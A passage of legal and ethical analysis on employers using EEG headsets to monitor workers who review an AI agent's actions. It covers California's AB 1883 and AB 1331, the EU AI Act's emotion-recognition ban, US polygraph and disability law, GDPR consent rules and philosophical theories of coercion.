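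Under section 1581(b), an employer may still use a surveillance tool "to ensure safety, or otherwise if it does not meet the specifications" of the ban. Suppose a hospital wants the radiologist who audits an AI tool's diagnoses to wear an EEG headset that warns of drowsiness. Patients could die if she misses an error, so the hospital has a real safety purpose.

Read broadly, the clause permits any tool that an employer uses for safety, as well as tools used for other purposes if they fall outside the ban. Under this reading, the hospital could use the headset. Some trade publications took this view before the governor signed the bill. HR Brew's *California lawmakers look to curb use of emotional AI at work* describes safety technology as an exception, and HR Dive reported, without mentioning any further condition, that employers could use surveillance tools to ensure safety.

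On a narrow reading, the clause covers a safety tool only if the tool also falls outside the ban. The clause would then merely confirm that cameras, badges and similar equipment remain legal, and the hospital could not use the headset. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg describes the clause this way.

The grammar favours the broad reading, because "if" comes after "otherwise" and seems to belong to it. Courts also try to avoid interpretations that leave words without effect, and "to ensure safety" has no effect on the narrow reading. But this second argument is weaker than it looks, because a tool outside the ban is legal anyway, so the rest of the clause has no effect on either reading.

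The versions in CalMatters show how the clause developed:

| Date in 2026 | Safety clause | Official digest |
|---|---|---|
| 12 February and 12 March | None | No mention of safety |
| 13 April | Allows safety tools, but not if they include AI that draws inferences from neural data or emotions | No mention of safety |
| 2 July | Drops that condition and adopts the present wording | Describes use "to ensure safety" as exempt |
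| 13 August | Unchanged | No longer mentions safety |

The July amendment is the best evidence for the broad reading. It removed an explicit rule against neural AI in safety tools, after the California Chamber of Commerce complained that the bill's ban on inferring emotion would affect in-vehicle tools that detect unsafe driving. The digest, a summary that the legislature's lawyers write, then described safety as an exemption. But the lawyers removed that description six weeks later, although the clause had not changed, which may mean they thought the description was wrong.

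The committee analyses suggest otherwise. Senate staff listed the restrictions that the July amendments would remove, such as those on analysing the way a worker walks, but did not mention allowing neural headsets for safety. That would be a strange omission if the amendments did allow them, because Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1883* (2026), an analysis from April, had used a safety headset as its main example of neural data collection at work. That headset, an EEG headband called SmartCap from a mine safety equipment company, warns wearers when they become tired or distracted. The committee noted that the customer owns the data and can follow it through a management application. However, the committee was analysing the April draft, which included the explicit condition, so its example does not settle what legislators meant in July.

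Courts seem somewhat more likely to adopt the narrow reading. The broad one would let many employers escape the ban by describing their headsets as safety equipment, and California courts usually interpret employment laws in favour of employees and read exceptions narrowly. But the wording is poor enough that the hospital could win, and no court has interpreted it yet.

The reviewers' employer has a weaker case even on the broad reading. A wrong refund or a deleted account can cost money, but it rarely threatens anyone's safety in the ordinary sense. Any safety argument would also be much less credible if managers used the scores in annual reviews. Whether a headset is necessary for safety is a separate question.

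### Recording without AI

An employer could probably avoid AB 1883's ban by recording EEG without AI, for example with headsets that only store the signal for a technician to look at after something goes wrong. Earlier drafts barred employers from collecting neural data with any surveillance tool, but the July amendments limited the ban to tools that use AI.

In practice the gap may be small, because the twenty reviewers would produce 160 hours of EEG a day, too much for anyone to read by eye. The employer would need software, and a trained classifier clearly counts as AI. It is less clear whether a fixed formula does. If the headset buzzed whenever the alpha rhythm passed a set level, the employer could argue that the device followed a rule and inferred nothing.

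The company might also record brain activity for a year without AI, then run a classifier over the stored files and argue that collection had ended before it used AI. A prosecutor could reply that an attention score is information generated by measuring the brain, so software that produces such scores is collecting neural data. The prosecutor's argument seems better, since the company would otherwise obtain the records that the ban is meant to prevent, but the act does not clearly settle the point.

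### Contractors and defence work

AB 1883 protects only employees. Earlier versions also covered independent contractors, but senators removed contractors in August, after business groups argued that they differ from employees and that including them would add to the administrative burden. The company might therefore be free to make its reviewers wear headsets if it hired them directly as independent contractors.

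However, a worker whom a company calls a contractor may still legally be an employee. California's Labor Code generally treats a worker as an employee unless the hiring company shows that she is free from its control, does work outside its usual business, and has an independent trade of her own. Some occupations fall under different tests. A company that measured a reviewer's attention every minute and locked her approval button would have trouble showing that it did not control her work.

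The act seems unlikely to cover true contractors, because the final Assembly analysis in CalMatters lists the removal of independent contractors among the Senate's changes. A lawyer could still argue that the act covers them, because it defines "employ" as "to engage, suffer, or permit to work", and "engage" could include contractors. A reviewer who works through a staffing agency has a stronger claim to coverage, since both the agency and its client can count as her employer.

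Section 1583 exempts the development of aircraft for the national airspace, and of products or services for national security, military, space or defence purposes. The exemption applies only to operations covered by a federal statute, regulation or binding contract, and only where the surveillance tool is reasonably necessary to comply with it.

Suppose a company develops drone software for the military and an employee reviews code that an AI agent wrote. If the company's military contract requires it to use headsets to check reviewers for fatigue, the exemption probably applies. If the contract only requires secure and reliable code, the company would have to explain why it could not meet that requirement without headsets. An employee who approves customer refunds at the same company would keep the act's full protection.

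### Who can enforce the ban

Section 1582 assigns enforcement to the Labor Commissioner, who heads the state's labour-standards division, and to public prosecutors. The Commissioner can investigate, order temporary relief, issue a citation or sue. In a lawsuit, either can seek an injunction, punitive damages, legal fees and a penalty of up to $500 for each violation. Cities and counties may pass stronger rules.

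Enforcement will depend heavily on the Commissioner's priorities. Earlier drafts required the Commissioner to enforce the law, but the final version only permits it. The division mainly handles unpaid wages and retaliation, and legislative staff expected the new work to cost it about $2.5 million a year. A reviewer can complain about her headset, but her complaint may have to wait behind wage claims.

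Until August, the bill would have let workers and their unions sue for damages themselves. Its author agreed in the Senate Appropriations Committee to delete that right, as California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* also reports. But the bill still contains a sentence from earlier drafts that lets "an employee, the Labor Commissioner, or a public prosecutor" recover a penalty, either as a statutory penalty paid to the employee or as a civil penalty, but not both.

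The surviving sentence may be a drafting mistake. AB 1331, another surveillance bill the governor signed the same day, has very similar enforcement rules but no such sentence, according to GovBuddy's *AB 1331* (2026). It would be odd to delete a right to sue and restore it two paragraphs later in a rule about double payment. A narrower reading is that the sentence lets an employee receive the money when the Commissioner brings the case.

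Employees may also be able to enforce AB 1883 through California's Private Attorneys General Act, which lets them sue on the state's behalf for civil penalties under the Labor Code, with most of the money going to the state. A Senate committee analysis mentions the act as background to AB 1883 but does not discuss whether it would apply. The act plausibly applies, because AB 1883 is part of the Labor Code and provides for a civil penalty. Legislators removed a worker's own claim for damages from the bill, and an employer would argue that they meant to rule out private lawsuits altogether, but a claim on the state's behalf is legally different from a worker's own claim.

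### From $500 to $2.2 million

The act sets a penalty for "each violation" but does not define what counts as one. For the twenty reviewers, with 220 shifts a year each, the maximum depends almost entirely on how a court counts:

| What counts as one violation | Calculation | Maximum for a year |
|---|---|---|
| The whole headset programme | $500 | $500 |
| Each reviewer | 20 × $500 | $10,000 |
| Each reviewer's shift | 20 × 220 × $500 | $2.2 million |
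| Each one-minute score | 20 × 220 × 480 × $500 | $1.056 billion |

A $10,000 fine would hardly deter a large company, which might treat it as part of the equipment's price. A possible $2.2 million penalty would probably make its lawyers cancel the project. The billion-dollar figure is absurd, and a court could avoid it because the act allows penalties of *up to* $500.

The first two versions of the bill set the penalty at $500 "per employee for each violation", but the April amendments deleted "per employee". An employer could therefore argue for the lower figures, on the grounds that legislators no longer wanted to multiply the penalty by the number of workers. However, the ban concerns using a tool "on employees", so putting a headset on each new person looks like a separate use. Counting one violation per reviewer seems the most natural reading for a single day, but it is less clear whether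 each further day counts as a new violation.

### What unions and employers argued

The California Federation of Labor Unions, which sponsored the bill, argued that AI removes a practical limit on surveillance because an employer no longer needs a person to watch the screens and can monitor everyone continuously. It also objected to opaque algorithms that may be unreliable or biased. Emotion software, for example, can misread cultural differences in how people express themselves.

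The federation warned, in a letter quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, that employers could use neural data to work out "private opinions and feelings" that workers had not chosen to share. Current headsets cannot do much of this, but the federation had stronger evidence that companies want to infer mental states. It described emotion recognition software at the insurers MetLife and Humana that monitored whether call-centre workers sounded happy and showed supervisors which workers had received the most prompts to change their tone. It also quoted the headset maker Emotiv, which promotes knowing a worker's "true mental and cognitive state" as a way to improve returns.

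Employers mostly objected to the bill's breadth. The Chamber of Commerce, quoted in the California Assembly's *AB 1883* (2026), accepted limits on using such tools against workers, but argued that a blanket ban would affect legitimate uses such as detecting unsafe driving, identifying theft or flagging inappropriate behaviour towards customers. Cities and counties worried that the bill would affect routine tools, including security cameras, identity badges and Slack, and said it could obstruct fraud investigations.

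The July amendments resolved much of this criticism, since a badge reader does not collect neural data or infer emotion. Some of the remaining criticism was out of date. The final Assembly analysis still quotes Fresno County's complaint about penalties of $500 "per employee", four months after legislators deleted those words. But the problem with safety tools remains. Oakland Privacy, a campaign group that supported the bill, replied that employers could achieve the same goals just as well by other methods. That is often true for people who review refunds but less obviously true for a lone driver at night, although a camera that detects closing eyes would probably remain legal.

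### AB 1331 covers only bathrooms

As passed, AB 1331 deals only with monitoring in bathrooms. It has no rule on break rooms, off-duty hours or implants, and it does not give reviewers a right to take off their monitoring devices during breaks. CalMatters' *AB 1331* (2026) traces earlier versions of the bill, which would have limited monitoring in employee-only areas and let workers leave devices behind during off-duty hours.

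Under the final text in GovBuddy, an employer may not use a surveillance tool to monitor employees in a workplace bathroom without a court order. Employees may leave such tools behind when they go in, unless the law requires them to remain available during breaks. An employer may still require employees to carry a badge or alarm for identification or safety, but only if the device records no sound or video and has no AI attached.

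AB 1331 matters to the reviewers mainly if their employer uses a device that AB 1883 allows, such as a wristband that estimates drowsiness without measuring the nervous system. Under AB 1331, a reviewer could normally leave the wristband at her desk when she went to the bathroom, but she would have no right to take it off for lunch.

### The European ban on emotion recognition

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned using AI to infer people's emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so European employers have much more reason to worry about a violation than Californian employers do.

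The European ban depends on what the software infers, while half of California's ban depends on what the device measures. The AI Act's preamble lists happiness, sadness, anger, surprise and shame as examples of emotions. It treats pain and fatigue as physical states rather than emotions, and excludes systems that detect fatigue in pilots or drivers to prevent accidents. The European ban would therefore not cover an EEG headset that detected only drowsiness, even in an office, but California's would unless the safety clause applied.

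The distinction makes some sense, since being too tired to work is closer to a fact about the body than to a private attitude. But a European employer could record EEG to detect fatigue and later be tempted to analyse the same recordings for emotion. The GDPR's general limits on data would still apply.

Attention is harder to classify than fatigue. The preamble's list of emotions does not include it, but the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices cite using emotion recognition to infer students' interest and attention as an example of a banned practice in schools. An employer that scored its reviewers' attention could not safely assume that the exclusion for fatigue applied.

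For a similar reason, it is uncertain whether the ban covers inferring doubt from an error-related potential. The act's definition of an emotion recognition system covers intentions as well as emotions, but the ban mentions only emotions. Software would be inferring a listed emotion if it reported that the reviewer was surprised by an agent's request, but an intention if it reported that she had really meant to reject it.

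The exceptions for medicine and safety are narrow. According to the Commission's guidelines, safety means protecting life and health, not preventing theft or fraud, and the exceptions do not cover general monitoring of stress at work. A hospital might justify detecting panic in someone who supervises a surgical robot, but the company with the twenty reviewers could not use the safety exception to detect anxiety about refunds. Emotion recognition that qualifies for an exception is still high-risk, so the AI Act's stricter requirements will apply to it from December 2027.

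The European ban also covers only inferences from biometric data, meaning data about a person's body or behaviour, such as facial expressions, voice or typing rhythm. It would not cover software that inferred a reviewer's mood from the words in her messages, though California's ban would.

| Monitoring of a reviewer | AB 1883 | EU ban |
|---|---|---|
| AI detects drowsiness from EEG | Barred, unless the safety clause applies | Allowed |
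| AI scores attention from EEG | Barred, unless the safety clause applies | Uncertain |
| AI detects drowsiness from a webcam | Probably allowed | Allowed |
| AI detects frustration from a webcam | Barred, unless the safety clause applies | Barred, except for medical or safety reasons |
| AI detects frustration from the words in chat messages | Barred, unless the safety clause applies | Allowed |
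| A device records EEG without AI | Probably allowed | Allowed |

"Allowed" in the table means only that the particular ban does not apply.

### When a headset becomes a lie detector

Outside California, reviewers in the United States would have to rely partly on federal laws that long predate attention headsets. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from requiring, requesting or suggesting that an employee take a lie detector test, and from disciplining anyone who refuses. The act covers polygraphs, voice stress analysers and any similar device used to give an opinion about a person's honesty.

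A headset used only to measure drowsiness is not a lie detector, because it is not used to form an opinion about honesty. But suppose a reviewer wearing one approves a fraudulent refund and says that she did not notice anything wrong. If her employer searched the same EEG recording for an error-related potential to find out whether she was lying, it would very probably be using a lie detector.

The case is less clear when software overrules a reviewer's approval because of an apparent error response. Reporting that she did not mean what she pressed sounds like judging her sincerity, but the employer could say it was looking for slips, not dishonesty. The answer probably depends on what the employer does next. If it asks her to confirm the action, it is treating the signal as a possible slip, but if it calls her to a disciplinary meeting about why she approved something she "knew" was wrong,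 it is treating the signal as evidence of a lie.

The act lets private employers use polygraphs in some investigations of theft and other economic losses. This exception covers only polygraphs, which must record breathing, heart activity and skin conductance, so an EEG headset that recorded none of these would not qualify, even if it were more accurate. Employees can sue for violations and generally cannot sign away their rights in advance. The act does not apply to government employers, so it would not protect a reviewer at a federal agency or a city hall.

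### When a headset becomes a medical examination

The Americans with Disabilities Act bars employers with at least 15 employees from requiring a current employee to undergo a medical examination unless it is "job-related and consistent with business necessity". Most courts that have considered the question let employees without a disability enforce this rule too.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the act, defines a medical examination as a test that seeks information about a person's physical or mental impairments or health. Its guidance lists several factors, including whether the test uses medical equipment and whether it measures the body's responses to a task as well as performance. An employer can time an employee's run without conducting a medical examination, but measuring the runner's heart rate can make the test a medical examination.

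By the same reasoning, a short reaction-time test before a shift would probably not be a medical examination, while an EEG recording during the shift might well be. The EEOC gave EEG as an example of possible medical testing in a 2024 fact sheet on wearable devices, but has since removed the fact sheet from its website. An employer would argue that its headset only measures attention and does not diagnose anything. That argument is somewhat persuasive for a device that shows only "alert" or "drowsy", but much less so for one that stores raw EEG.

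An employer's stated purpose may not determine whether a test is a medical examination. In *Karraker v. Rent-A-Center* (2005), a company had used a psychological test in deciding on promotions and said that it wanted to learn about personality traits. A federal appeals court held that the test was a medical examination, partly because it was designed to help reveal mental illness. The comparison with a headset is imperfect, because attention scores are not designed to diagnose depression. It is closer if the employer buys a clinical EEG system and relabels it.

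If the headset counts as a medical examination, the employer will normally need objective evidence that a particular employee's medical condition is affecting her work or making her dangerous. If a reviewer has repeatedly fallen asleep at her desk, the employer might have a reason to ask for an examination, but that would not justify testing all twenty reviewers every minute. The EEOC's guidance gives employers more room to conduct periodic examinations for jobs that affect public safety, such as firefighting, but requires them to design the examinations narrowly around specific concerns. This might help the hospital justify a short check before each shift, but it would be a weak basis for recording the radiologist's EEG all day.

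The act also requires employers to keep the results of medical examinations confidential and separate from ordinary personnel files. Supervisors may learn about restrictions on an employee's work, such as a need for more breaks, but may not see the underlying results. A dashboard that showed a supervisor each reviewer's minute-by-minute scores would very likely break that rule.

A related provision covers tests that tend to screen out people with disabilities. Suppose the software mistakes a feature of one reviewer's ADHD for inattention and gives her three times as many false alarms as her colleagues get. If the employer dismissed her because of her scores, it would have to show that the scores were job-related and necessary for the business. That would be hard if she caught as many of the agents' errors as everyone else.

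## What makes an employee's consent valid

California's ban on neural surveillance applies even if a reviewer agrees to be monitored. Elsewhere, a signed form may not make an employer's headsets lawful, because a signature is only evidence of consent. The consent itself may be invalid if the reviewer signed because she feared losing her job, and even a willing reviewer cannot know what future software may find in her recordings.

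### The parts of valid consent

The GDPR defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020) explain how the EU's data-protection authorities interpret those words. Consent would also mean little without capacity, the ability to understand and make a decision, though the definition does not mention it.

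| Part of consent | What would satisfy it | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | The reviewer decides when she is rested and has had time to ask questions | A supervisor asks her to sign after a night shift, when she can barely follow the form |
| Information | A plain notice explains what the headset records, what the score does, who sees it and how often it is wrong | The notice describes a "wellness device" and does not mention the locked approval button |
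| Specific purpose | She agrees only to let the software pace her queue | One tick covers pacing, training the AI agent and annual reviews |
| Voluntary choice | She can refuse and keep the same pay, shifts and prospects | Reviewers who refuse get the worst shifts |
| Withdrawal | She can switch the headset off at any time, on the screen where she agreed to it | She has to book a meeting with the personnel department |

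An adult employee's capacity to consent is rarely in doubt, and ordinary tiredness doesn't remove it. But a company that monitors fatigue could easily ask for consent at a bad moment, for example by showing a request to extend the monitoring just after the headset has detected drowsiness. The company could avoid this by asking the next morning.

The European Data Protection Board lists the minimum information a person needs to give valid consent, including who controls the data, what type of data they will collect, the purpose of each use and the right to withdraw. The list doesn't include how accurate the headset is, although the board accepts that some situations call for more information. A reviewer surely needs to know if most of the headset's alarms are likely to be false, because otherwise she can't judge what she is risking.

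She must also agree actively. In *Opinion 2/2017 on data processing at work* (2017), the Article 29 Working Party, the board's predecessor, rules out treating a device's default settings as consent. If the EEG counts as health data, the GDPR also requires her to make an express statement, so putting on a headset she found on her desk would not be enough.

Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. In the board's example, a music festival breaks this rule by obtaining consent with one click but making people phone a call centre during business hours to withdraw it. After a withdrawal, the company must stop the processing and delete the data unless it has another legal ground for keeping them. It cannot ask for consent and then switch to a different ground when someone says no.

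A penalty for withdrawing can also invalidate the original consent. In another of the board's examples, a phone app works less well after a user stops sharing movement data that the app didn't need. The board concludes that the user never validly consented, so the company must delete all the movement data it collected from her. By the same reasoning, if a reviewer gave up her headset in March and lost her preferred shifts, her employer would probably have to delete her recordings from January too. Deleting the recordings would not remove their effect on an algorithm already trained on them, so she would need to know about any such training before she agreed.

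### Consenting to inferences that nobody can make yet

Suppose a reviewer agrees in January to let a headset estimate her drowsiness, and the company stores the raw EEG. In June the vendor releases an update that estimates the risk of depression from the same files. Nobody could have told her about this in January. *The challenge of wearable neurodevices for workplace monitoring* (2024), a paper on EU law, argues that neither employer nor employee can be certain what neural monitoring will reveal, partly because the signals may contain information the employee is unaware of. It concludes that an employee's consent to such monitoring is hard to call informed or specific.

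This argument seems too broad if it covers every headset. People validly consent to surgery without knowing exactly how it will turn out, and new software might also detect an illness in an old voice recording. The difficulty comes mainly from keeping the headset's recording, since the June update could not analyse a signal the device had already deleted.

An employer that wants to keep the files could ask for broad consent, with one signature covering "any analysis related to my work". This would make a new analysis in June convenient, but only because the employer told the reviewer so little in January. The board's guidelines quote earlier advice that purposes such as "IT-security purposes" or "future research" are usually too vague without more detail. The GDPR's preamble allows people to consent to whole areas of scientific research, but managing a refund team does not count as scientific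 research.

With separate consent, the reviewer answers yes or no to each use. She could let the software use her neural data to pace her queue but not to train the agent. The GDPR generally calls for separate consent when a company has several purposes. A bill in Illinois, SB 2994, would set a similar rule for companies that sell neurotechnology to consumers. According to Cooley (2026), the bill as introduced would require one express consent for sharing neural data with most third parties and another for uses beyond the product's main purpose.

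Separate consent gives a reviewer more control over known uses, but a form can't list a use that nobody has thought of. Long forms also cause what the board calls click fatigue, where people get so many requests that they stop reading them. This is a particular concern with people who already spend their working day answering approval prompts.

Renewed consent deals better with the June update, because the company has to ask again before it adds the new inference. Sosa Navarro recounts a hypothetical from the legal scholar Allan McCay, in which law firms charge clients for a lawyer's measured attention instead of for hours worked. If a firm's lawyers had consented to the collection of attention scores for scheduling breaks, the firm would need new consent before it used the scores for billing, unless it had another legal ground.

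However, the GDPR's rule depends mainly on the purpose, and a new inference can serve an old purpose. If the June update estimated stress to pace the queue, the employer could say the purpose had not changed. The board also says that consent stops being valid when the processing changes considerably, which would probably cover an estimate of depression but might not cover a smaller change. A clearer rule would require new consent for each new kind of inference about the mind and treat silence as refusal.

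Asking for separate consent at the start, and again for new inferences, seems the best of these arrangements. It would still fail if the reviewer could not safely say no in June.

### What the laws require

The main difference between these laws is what happens when a person does nothing.

| Law | Must the company ask first? | How can the person stop? | Does it help a reviewer at work? |
|---|---|---|---|
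| Vermont's consumer privacy act, from 2028 | Yes | She can revoke consent as easily as she gave it, and processing must stop within 15 days | No |
| Vermont's neurological-rights law | It has no rule | It recognises a right to change one's decision but sets no procedure | Hardly, because employers have no duties under it |
| California's consumer privacy act | Generally no | She can ask the company to limit its use of the data | Yes, if her employer is large enough |
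| GDPR | Yes, if the company relies on consent | She can withdraw consent as easily as she gave it, and the processing must stop | Yes, but her consent is rarely valid |

Colorado, Connecticut and Montana also require consent first, but their laws do little for employees. California instead gives people a right to limit use, so an employer may keep using a reviewer's data until she makes a request. After that, it may still collect the data but must restrict how it uses them. As in Alabama's bill, the limit depends partly on what an average consumer would expect, a standard that suits workplace headsets poorly. For EEG, California's new workplace ban will matter more.

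The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to consumer data privacy and online surveillance* (2026) defines consent much as the GDPR does, but its rules don't protect a reviewer at work. It adds that accepting general terms of use or closing a pop-up doesn't count as consent. Agreement obtained through "dark patterns" doesn't count either. These are designs that substantially impair a person's choice, such as a screen that hides the option to refuse. If a company changes its practices in a way that materially affects data it already holds, it must notify people and give them a reasonable opportunity to withdraw. This is weaker than asking again, because someone who overlooks the notice may stay enrolled. However, the act does require consent for a material new purpose that is incompatible with the old one.

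An earlier version of Vermont's neurological-rights law, H.814, had much stricter consent rules, which legislators removed. That version, published by the Vermont General Assembly, required written notice, then written informed consent, and another written consent before anyone shared the data with a named third party. If a person revoked consent, the company had ten days to destroy the records.

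Even the stricter version might not have covered the reviewers' headsets. It applied to data from a brain-computer interface, which it defined as a device that lets someone interact with a computer "by means of brain activity only". A reviewer wearing an attention headset still uses a mouse and keyboard.

The European Data Protection Board considers it unlikely that employees can refuse monitoring without fearing or risking harm, so it says consent should not be the legal basis for most data processing at work. Employers can rely on consent only in exceptional circumstances, when they can show that refusing has no adverse consequences at all.

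The Article 29 Working Party was even more sceptical about wearable devices. It thought employees were highly unlikely to be able to give valid explicit consent to an employer tracking their health data. It objected even if an outside company collected the data and gave the employer only group figures, because an employer with over a thousand staff could still identify individuals with certain conditions. Identifying individuals from averages would be much easier in a team of twenty.

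This guidance does not bind courts, and the 2017 opinion mostly interprets the law that the GDPR replaced. EU countries may also make more specific rules on employees' data. But the board repeated the main point about consent in 2020, so an employer that relied on signed consent forms would be taking a serious legal risk. Even with valid consent, the GDPR prohibits collecting data that the stated purpose does not require.

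UNESCO's Recommendation requires every worker's free consent to the use of neurotechnology, while European regulators doubt that workers can usually give it. These positions are compatible if consent is necessary but not sufficient, in which case an employer would need both the reviewer's free consent and a good reason for using the headset.

### Does employment make consent impossible?

The case against employees' consent can be set out as an argument:

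1. Consent is valid only if a person can refuse without suffering for it.
2. An employee depends on her employer for her income, and the employer also controls her shifts, references and promotion.
3. An employee who refuses neural monitoring will therefore suffer for it, or reasonably fear that she will.
4. A reasonable fear is enough to make her agreement unfree, even if the employer plans no penalty.
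5. Employees therefore cannot validly consent to neural monitoring.

The third premise is true of many employees but not all. A reviewer with rare skills or strong collective representation may have little to fear. According to *The challenge of wearable neurodevices for workplace monitoring*, for example, employers in Germany must negotiate with the works council, a body that employees elect, before introducing such devices. The board also allows for exceptions, since it calls free consent by employees unlikely rather than impossible.

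Employees agree to overtime, new duties and the job itself while depending on an employer, and few people think that all of these agreements are invalid. A critic could object that the fourth premise implies they are. But these agreements are about the work that the employer pays for, while a recording of someone's brain usually goes beyond it. Similarly, the GDPR presumes that consent is not free when a company makes a contract depend on data that the contract doesn't need.

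The argument applies equally to a webcam that scores attention, because nothing in it is specific to the brain. Neural recording mainly adds uncertainty about what the employer may learn later.

### A study, a second post and a promotion

Suppose a university laboratory pays one of the reviewers $60 to spend an evening checking an AI agent's work while wearing an EEG cap. Her employer has nothing to do with the study. The laboratory controls only the fee, so the second premise does not apply to her, and she is no worse off if she refuses. The board takes a similar view of a shopper who withdraws consent and loses only her personalised discounts. The reviewer's consent is probably valid if the researchers inform her properly and let her stop partway and keep the pay she has earned.

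Her consent would be much more doubtful if, for instance, her manager recruited her or the laboratory sent her individual results to her employer. A very large fee could also put pressure on someone in debt. The GDPR does not forbid incentives, but an organisation that offers one has to show that consent was still free.

The company might offer each reviewer a choice between a post with a headset and an equally paid post without one. This resembles the board's main example of valid consent at work, in which a film crew records part of an office and employees who don't want to appear get equivalent desks elsewhere. The third premise fails if the two posts are equal, but equal pay is not enough to make them so, because the unmonitored post could still have worse hours, duller cases or no prospect of promotion.

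The company would have to provide the alternative itself. The board rejects the argument that customers have a free choice because another company offers a similar service, and the argument that an employee could work somewhere else seems even weaker.

The comparison with the film crew is imperfect because filming ends after a day or so, while a headset could record a reviewer for years. She would therefore need to be able to change posts later, on the same terms. Managers also must not treat her choice as a sign that she was tired or had something to hide. With those protections her consent seems genuine, although a European regulator might still doubt it if the recordings contained health data.

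In the last case, a reviewer can keep her present job without a headset but must wear one to be promoted. Her consent is probably invalid under the GDPR, because she has a reasonable claim to be considered for promotion on the quality of her work, and refusing could reduce her pay for the rest of her career. Her employer might compare the promotion to the shopper's discount, as a bonus she is free to decline, but the shopper has no such claim to a personalised discount. The Illinois bill would probably forbid the condition directly.

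If the senior post requires the headset because it involves irreversible actions, as the employer might argue, then that need has to justify the monitoring, and her signature adds little to that justification. If the post does not require the headset, the employer has no good reason to make promotion depend on wearing it.

### Reviewers who want the headset

A total ban would override the wishes of employees who want help with fatigue. A reviewer on night shifts might like a headset that vibrates when she starts to doze, and she could reasonably resent a law that forbade it for her own protection. Bublitz's version of cognitive liberty would arguably protect her choice to wear it. A ban on headsets might also lead her employer to install a camera instead. *The challenge of wearable neurodevices for workplace monitoring* reports Farahany's argument that constant video of a driver may be more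 intrusive than an EEG device that looks only for fatigue. The paper also notes that experts disagree about how well such devices work.

Supporters of a ban can reply that the law has to consider her colleagues too. If the company is allowed to accept volunteers, the other reviewers may find it harder to refuse. The evidence that headsets reliably detect fatigue in new users is also weak, so volunteers may lose less under a ban than they expect.

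But an employer can help her without seeing her data. The Article 29 Working Party says that when an organisation gives its employees fitness trackers as gifts, only the employee should have access to the resulting health data. The employer could buy the reviewer a headset on the same terms. It should first check the manufacturer's privacy policy, since the manufacturer might otherwise misuse the data. The headset would warn her when she was drowsy, and she would decide whether to take a break. The employer would have to let her take it without asking to see the warning.

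This would give most volunteers what they want, so a ban on employers' access to neural data is easier to defend than a ban on the devices. The distinction is harder to apply to some disabled employees. UNESCO's guide points out that brain-computer interfaces could help people with motor or speech impairments return to work. A paralysed reviewer who approved refunds by brain signal would have to let her employer's software receive some neural data, though it would need only her commands. Read literally, California's ban might cover such a device if her employer supplied it, even at her request.

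## How workplace monitoring becomes coercive

An employer that gives a reviewer a headset and never sees the readings puts little pressure on her. The pressure starts when something such as her job, a bonus or her preferred shifts depends on wearing it. Monitoring is coercive when a person accepts it to avoid a penalty the employer is not entitled to impose. It is often hard to say which penalties those are. Companies have put EEG sensors on miners and, reportedly, on factory workers in China, but the evidence that they used the sensors is stronger than the evidence that they coerced anyone.

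### Threats and offers

Most modern work on coercion starts from a 1969 essay by the philosopher Robert Nozick. On his account, simplified from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, an employer coerces a reviewer into wearing a headset if:

1. the employer wants to stop her from refusing;
2. it tells her that it will respond to a refusal in a way that would make refusing worse for her than agreeing;
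3. she believes it;
4. she agrees, partly to avoid that response.

A bonus for wearing the headset could also fit Nozick's description of coercion, because a reviewer who refuses doesn't get the money. Nozick therefore has to separate threats from offers. Refusing a threat would leave her worse off than some baseline, while refusing an offer would not. He describes the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events", which can mean either what usually happens or what ought to happen.

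Nozick's best-known example is a slave whose owner beats him every morning. The owner promises to skip the next beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what the slave is entitled to. Kiener, in *Coercion*, calls these two comparisons the statistical baseline and the moral baseline. When they differ, Nozick uses the one the recipient prefers, so the slave faces a threat. That is the right answer for the slave, but the rule would work poorly in workplaces, because most reviewers would prefer a baseline without headsets, and even a well-justified new safety rule would count as a threat.

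Alan Wertheimer, whose 1987 book is the usual starting point for current work, judges coercion against a moral baseline. His test requires that the employer propose to make the reviewer worse off than she ought to be, which often means violating her rights, and that she have no reasonable alternative to giving in. If she would lose only her parking space, refusing would probably still be a reasonable alternative. European regulators doubt an employee's consent whenever refusing has any adverse consequence, so her consent could be invalid even though Wertheimer would not say that her employer had coerced her.

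Some penalties are wrong only because of the choice they punish. Kiener gives the example of a blackmailer who threatens to report a crime unless the criminal joins a clinical trial. Anyone may report a crime, but it is wrong to use that threat to force someone into a trial. Similarly, an employer may usually assign night shifts, but it should not assign them to punish someone for keeping her brain activity private. Penalties like this seem the most likely in practice, because a manager can always claim that the shifts had nothing to do with her refusal.

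Nozick's account leaves out two situations that matter at work. In the first, a manager never threatens anyone, but the whole team remembers what happened to the last person who said no. In the second, a reviewer refuses, loses her shifts and never gives in. Nozick would say that her employer only attempted coercion. Anderson's account in *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion* fits these cases better. As Kiener explains, Anderson focuses on how one person uses a large difference in power to limit another's options.

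### A job, a bonus and a certificate

Suppose a company requires every new reviewer to wear a headset. An applicant who declines is no worse off than before, so on the statistical baseline this is an offer. The moral baseline is harder to settle. Steel and Wendler (2022) discuss a similar problem in medicine (*Distinguishing appropriate from inappropriate conditions on research participation*). Nobody has a right to join a clinical trial, but people do have a right not to be turned away for inappropriate reasons. Researchers may require blood tests, for example, but may not require participants to wash the researchers' cars.

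By analogy, an applicant has no right to the job but may have a right not to lose it because of a condition that serves no proper purpose. Steel and Wendler accept unwelcome conditions that serve the wider ethical goals of research. Similar reasoning might justify requiring a headset for someone who supervises a surgical robot, if the headset worked, but it would not justify requiring one merely to help a manager rank the people who approve refunds.

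American law often treats "wear the device or lose your job" as hard bargaining, though it sounds more like a threat. Private-sector employment without a union contract is "at will" by default in every state except Montana, according to the Economic Policy Institute, so an employer can dismiss someone for almost any reason or none. The Commercial Division Blog describes a 2020 New York case in which an employee said he had signed a contract addendum under threat of dismissal. The court found no "wrongful threat" because the employer had a right to dismiss him at any time.

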